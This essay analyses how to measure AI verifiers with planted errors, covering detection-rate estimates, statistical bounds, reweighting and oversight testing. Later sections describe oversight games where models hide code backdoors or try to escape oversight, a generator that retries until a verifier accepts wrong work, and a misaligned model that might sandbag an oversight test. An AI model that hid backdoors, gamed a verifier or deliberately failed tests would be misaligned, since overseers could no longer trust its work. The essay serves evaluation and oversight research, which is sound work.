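Suppose the drug-trial report contains 60 natural errors, 40 local and 20 global. The verifier finds 80% of the local errors and 10% of the global ones, for a total of 32 + 2 = 34. The perturber plants only local errors, so the measured detection rate is 80%. The formula therefore estimates 34 ÷ 0.8 = 42.5 errors in total, with 8.5 remaining, but 26 actually remain, 18 of them global.

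The estimate is nearly right about local errors, since 8 of those remain. Planting more of them would make the figure of 8.5 more precise without bringing it any closer to 26. The result depends heavily on what the perturber plants:

| Planted errors | Measured detection rate | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All local | 80% | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Two thirds local, one third global | 56.7% | 60 | 26 |
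| Half local, half global | 45% | 75.6 | 41.6 |
| All global | 10% | 340 | 306 |

Only the second row is right, because its mix matches that of the natural errors. An engineer who doesn't know the natural mix can estimate each kind separately, which gives 32 ÷ 0.8 = 40 local errors and 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 global ones. The Air Force report describes models of this kind, which group errors by difficulty.

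Separate estimates need many planted errors where detection is poor. If the perturber plants 20 global errors and the verifier happens to find one or three of them instead of two, the estimate of 20 becomes 40 or 13. To measure a 10% detection rate with a standard error of two percentage points, the perturber would have to plant about 225 global errors. Each convincing design flaw may require a new analysis.

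Someone also has to confirm that the reported natural errors are real. If nobody checked and the verifier reported ten false alarms along with the 34 real errors, the first estimate would rise from 42.5 to 55. The higher estimate would be closer to the truth, but only because two mistakes partly cancel each other out.

### A range for untested errors

Sometimes nobody can plant errors of a certain kind. Let *w* be the share of natural errors that belong to untested kinds, *m* the miss rate on tested kinds, and *u* the unknown miss rate on untested ones. Then

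overall miss rate = (1 − *w*) · *m* + *w* · *u*

Since *u*, the miss rate on untested kinds of error, can be anything from 0 to 1, the test gives only a range for the overall miss rate. If the verifier misses 5% of tested errors and 30% of natural errors are of untested kinds, the range is 3.5% to 33.5%. In the drug-trial example, *m* is 20% and *w* is one third, so the range is 13.3% to 46.7%. The true rate is 26 out of 60, or 43.3%, near the top of that range.

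More practice on the tested kinds of error hardly helps, because a verifier that caught all of them could still miss anywhere from 0 to 30% of errors overall. If researchers instead could test half of the untested errors, the range would shrink from 30 percentage points to 15, however the verifier scored on them.

Even this range depends on the verifier catching natural errors of the tested kinds at least as often as planted ones. The small models that Wu and colleagues trained to correct themselves caught natural errors less often.

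### No misses in 300 trials

A verifier that catches every error in a test may still miss others. If its true miss rate is ε, the probability that it catches all of 300 independently drawn errors is (1 − ε)<sup>300</sup>. This is about 5% when the miss rate is 1%, so researchers who see no misses can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if they see no misses in *n* trials, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

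That bound applies only to the distribution the 300 errors came from. If the perturber changed 300 doses, the result shows only that the verifier rarely misses doses changed by that perturber. The trials must also be independent. If the 300 errors reuse ten templates, and the verifier catches either every error from a template or none, there are effectively only ten trials, and the bound rises to 26%.

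Choosing the best of many verifiers weakens the bound as well. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the same calculation to work out how many labelled solutions are enough to learn a verifier. When researchers pick a verifier that makes no errors on *n* examples from a set of *H* candidates, they can be confident, except with probability δ, that its error rate is at most

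(ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

With one candidate, 300 examples and δ of 5%, this gives 1%. With 1,000 candidates it gives 3.3%.

Both results assume that the verifier will face the same distribution in use, but using the verifier can change that distribution. Balcan and colleagues describe a model that learns from the verifier that one of its steps is wrong, replaces the step, and keeps trying until the verifier accepts the solution. Suppose the verifier accepts 1% of wrong solutions, and the model submits up to 100 wrong ones, each with the same independent chance of being accepted. The probability that the verifier accepts one of them is 63%, even though the 1% measured in testing was accurate for single attempts.

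### How common natural errors are

The range for untested errors depends on *w*, the share of natural errors that nobody tested. Litvak, who planted 100 errors in psychology papers, suggests estimating such shares by having the best review systems search real papers, sorting the errors they find into categories, and dividing each count by the detection rate for planted errors in that category. If the systems catch 10% of planted errors of some type, the real papers presumably contain ten times as many errors of that type as the systems found.

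This is Mills's formula applied to each category, and as Litvak acknowledges, it fails for categories in which no system catches any errors. The calculation is then 0 ÷ 0, which is consistent with any number of errors. A very low detection rate is nearly as uninformative. If the systems catch 1% of a certain kind of error and find none in a set of papers, those papers could still contain about 300 such errors.

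Litvak's data would be too sparse to estimate a detection rate for each category. The 100 errors came from a taxonomy of 62 categories, so most categories could have had only one or two. A category with one planted error can only have a detection rate of 0% or 100%.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tried to count natural errors in research papers, but it has a related problem because its detection rate comes from planted errors. Its checker used one GPT-5 call to find mistakes and another to discard false alarms. Across 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal, the checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes from 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). They then planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them.

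These figures allow a rough seeding estimate. If 83% of the 4.7 mistakes flagged per paper are real and the checker catches 60% of natural mistakes, a paper contains about 4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60 = 6.5 mistakes. The confirmation rate may not hold for all papers, because the 60 papers were chosen from those in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious. The table applies Litvak's reweighting to the categories in the study.

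| Where the mistake is | Share of flagged mistakes | Detection rate on planted mistakes | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 54.0% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Text | 31.4% | 55.9% | 35% |
| Tables and figures | 9.3% | 61.9% | 9% |
| Cross-references | 5.3% | 53.8% | 6% |

The reweighting changes little because the checker's detection rates are similar across the four categories. But the categories describe where a mistake appears, not whether it is local or global. Bianchi and colleagues also considered experimental design too subjective and told both models not to comment on it, so the study does not estimate how common flawed designs are. The errors it counts are the easiest to confirm and also the easiest to plant.

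Another method estimates the total number of errors without planting any. Two reviewers search the same work independently. If one finds *t* errors, the other finds *s*, and *c* errors appear on both lists, the total is about *s* × *t* ÷ *c*. Suppose two verifiers each find 80% of the 40 local errors in the drug-trial report and 10% of the 20 global ones. Each finds 34 errors, and on average about 26 appear on both lists, which gives an estimate of 45 errors when there are actually 60. The estimate is too low because both verifiers tend to miss the same errors. There is also little evidence on how well the method works in practice. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) notes that few studies had compared its predictions with the number of defects actually left in real software documents.

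Experts could read a random sample of papers closely instead. They would miss some errors too, but researchers could use their counts to estimate that *w* probably lies between, say, 10% and 50%. With a 5% miss rate on tested kinds, the overall miss rate would be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%. Reporting that wide range would be more honest than reporting a detection rate of 95%.

### A stronger opponent

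A detection score also depends on who is hiding the errors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, in which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A verifier that wins 90% of its rounds has odds of nine to one. Against an opponent rated 400 points higher than the first at the same game, its odds would fall to 0.9 to one, and it would win about 47% of rounds.

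In one study, language models played overseer and adversary in four games, and each model received a separate rating for each role. The study then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | As general ability rises | Estimated success, 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
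| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one player who is secretly against them | Both roles improve, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The judge improves, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful change hidden in a working program | The adversary improves much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a simulated company | The overseer improves, the adversary hardly does | 9.4% |

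The last column is calculated from fitted lines, not counted from games. It assumes that a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, until the chain covers a gap of 400 points in general ability. Oversight has to succeed at every link, so the probabilities multiply. Ten links that each succeed 95% of the time would all succeed only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of links that gives the best chance of success, and that chance generally fell as the gap grew. Debate's figure looks much better than the others partly because a judge who tosses a coin would be right half the time.

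Backdoor Code is an error-injection game. The adversary alters a solution to a programming problem so that it still passes the original tests but gives a wrong answer on an input the adversary chooses, which serves as the validity check. In one successful attempt, GPT-4o altered a program about rubbish collection so that it failed to account for leftover rubbish on the second-to-last day under certain conditions, and only three of the overseers noticed.

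Adversaries in this game improved steeply with capability. More capable models more often produced a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. This is mildly reassuring about detection, though the backdoors were short local changes that a person would often find obvious. The game did not test attacks that span several files, as real ones can. The models were also only playing a role, and all date from early 2025 or before.

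### Testing oversight with the overseen model

To avoid extrapolating from weaker models, some AI safety researchers suggest that developers train a copy of the overseen model to defeat an oversight process before relying on that process. The copy has to do something bad that the overseers approve of but that the developers can recognise as bad by other means. This is called a proxy failure because it stands in for the harmful act the developers fear.

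Suppose a company worries that a model could hide a security hole in the software it writes. The developers train a copy of the model to write code that passes review and then deletes a specific file on a server the model isn't supposed to reach. They can easily check whether the file is gone. If extensive training doesn't produce code that both passes review and deletes the file, they have some evidence that the review would also stop the real attack.

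In a simple version, the copy's reward is

*R* = α · *R*<sub>oversight</sub> − (1 − α) · *R*<sub>true</sub>

*R*<sub>oversight</sub> is the score from the process under test, and *R*<sub>true</sub> is the score from a more reliable judge, such as experts with more time or information. When α is 1, the copy is optimised only for a high *R*<sub>oversight</sub>. As α falls, it trades some *R*<sub>oversight</sub> for a lower *R*<sub>true</sub>. The developers then look for the worst behaviour among copies whose *R*<sub>oversight</sub> is still within the normal range.

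The test is only as good as its proxy, which must meet two requirements. Developers must be able to confirm the proxy failure without relying on the oversight they are testing, and the model must be able to cause that failure if, and only if, it could get away with the real harm. Deleting the file meets the second requirement fairly well, because the hard part of both acts is gaining access to the server. Code that deletes a file on the programmer's own machine would not meet it, because it doesn't need that access.

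The method could represent global flaws that most error-injection games exclude, because it defines failure by its result and lets the agent choose the means. For example, suppose several large trials have established a drug's true effect. The developers give the agent data from one small trial and reward it for a report that the overseers, who see only the small trial, approve but whose conclusion the large trials contradict. The agent may leave out patients, change the comparison group, slant the summary or combine all three. A second reliable judge would still have to separate these reports from sound ones that reached the wrong conclusion because a small trial can mislead by chance.

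Developers can sometimes test overseers without knowing the right answer. They can train two copies of a model to give seriously inconsistent answers and to get both approved by the overseers. If this succeeds, at least one approved answer must be bad, even if nobody knows which. But if the test fails to produce such a pair, the overseers might still be reliably approving the same wrong answer.

A negative result is also hard to interpret in general. The training may have been too weak to find a strategy that exists, especially if success is so rare that the copy never finds it by chance. A misaligned copy might also deliberately fail the test and save the strategy for later. The researchers who favour this approach think developers can often detect or prevent this, but they accept that doing so needs serious work. They also want developers to repeat the test in every setting where they deploy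 the model, because a pass in one setting may not hold in another.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Theory can reduce some of this uncertainty, but only under strong assumptions. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a verifier that learns while a generator reacts to its verdicts, the situation where an ordinary test score fails. The generator proposes one step at a time and tries again when the verifier rejects a step. The finished system either produces a complete solution or answers "I don't know".

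A verifier makes a soundness error when it accepts a wrong step and a completeness error when it rejects a correct one. If it may make both kinds, it can learn from 1,024 candidate rules with at most ten mistakes by following the majority of the remaining rules, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If it must never accept a wrong step, some sets of 1,024 rules force it to reject correct steps 1,023 times, though allowing a single soundness error can reduce the total number of mistakes to one.

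The main theorem limits how often the finished system produces a wrong solution. It applies to the generator and verifier together, so it covers the retries, which a bound from 300 planted errors does not. It still requires that the problems come from the same distribution as in training, that the generator be unchanged, and that at least one candidate rule be perfect.

The framework also assumes that the verifier can check each step "locally", given the problem and the steps before it. A changed digit can be checked this way, but an omission might not be, because a solution can consist entirely of valid steps and never address part of the question. Balcan and colleagues note that their definition does not by itself require a solution to make progress, and that an expert who labels the steps could also be asked to judge progress.

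They also show why training a verifier on recordings of an expert can leave a gap. In their example, the generator behaves normally until the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, and then often proposes a particular bad step. The expert never makes that mistake, so the bad step never appears in the recordings. A verifier trained on them must either reject a lot of sound work or risk accepting the bad step. A fixed set of planted errors could have the same gap if the overseen system responds to false alarms in ways the perturber did not anticipate.

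### Is failure on local edits decisive?

A verifier that can't find a changed digit probably can't find a flawed design either. If so, a low score on local edits would be enough to reject a verifier, even though a high score wouldn't show that it can find flawed designs. Local edits would then be a useful first test, since they are easy to plant.

A system can be better at finding some types of error than others. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on single-point changes to proofs than on long wrong proofs, and the fact-listing pipeline of Fox and colleagues was better at omissions than at false statements. In Litvak's test, the commercial tool Refine.ink caught 57 errors, 14 fewer than the best model. It was among the strongest systems on study design and statistics but among the weakest on causal inference and missing information. It also caught more of the errors that the best model missed than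 any other system did.

Suppose a second verifier examines the drug-trial report and finds 20% of the local errors and 70% of the global ones. It finds 8 + 14 = 22 errors, compared with 34 for the first verifier. It would score 20% on a test with only local errors, and the developers would probably discard it. But if the two verifiers' misses are independent within each kind of error, together they find 84% of the local errors and 73% of the global ones, or about 48 of the 60. However, if each verifier wrongly flags 10% of sound reports, the pair could wrongly flag up to 20%.

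A low score can also result from the test conditions. A verifier without the trial's protocol can't tell that 50 mg should be 5 mg, and Claude Code caught about twice as many errors in astrophysics papers once it had detailed instructions. Developers should rule out such causes before they reject a verifier.

A verifier that fails on local edits is unfit to be the only check, because missing a tenfold dosing error can kill a patient, however well the verifier judges study designs. The failure is also a bad sign in a general-purpose model that had the protocol and clear instructions, since it suggests careless reading. But a specialist that misses local edits may still be useful alongside a verifier with the opposite strengths.

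### What a test report should state

A single detection rate hides most of what a developer needs to know. For a verifier of drug-trial reports, a more useful record might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Kind of error | Who planted it | How the label was confirmed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | A language model | Comparison with the protocol | 285 of 300 |
| Omitted patients | A language model | Patient data and a reporting checklist | 9 of 40 |
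| Wrong comparison group | Experts, with an agent rerunning the analysis | The conclusion changed | 2 of 15 |
| Misleading summary | Not tested | – | – |
| Many small biased choices | Not tested | – | – |

Pooling the first three rows gives a detection rate of 83%, which mostly reflects how many numbers the perturber changed. Small counts also leave the rate uncertain, since finding 2 out of 15 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

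The record should include the perturber's model and version, whether it trained against this verifier, and whether the verifier trained on its errors. These details matter because a verifier may have learned patterns specific to one perturber's errors. The record should also include how many planted errors the validity check discarded and why, since a check that removes every ambiguous case makes the test easier.

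False alarms need to be measured separately, on sound reports that resemble the flawed ones. For omissions, these would be reports that leave out only minor facts, and for design flaws, reports with unusual but defensible methods.

Finally, the record should list the untested kinds of error and give a range for how common they are, with its source. Without that range, nobody can calculate an overall miss rate from the other figures, however many errors the perturber planted.
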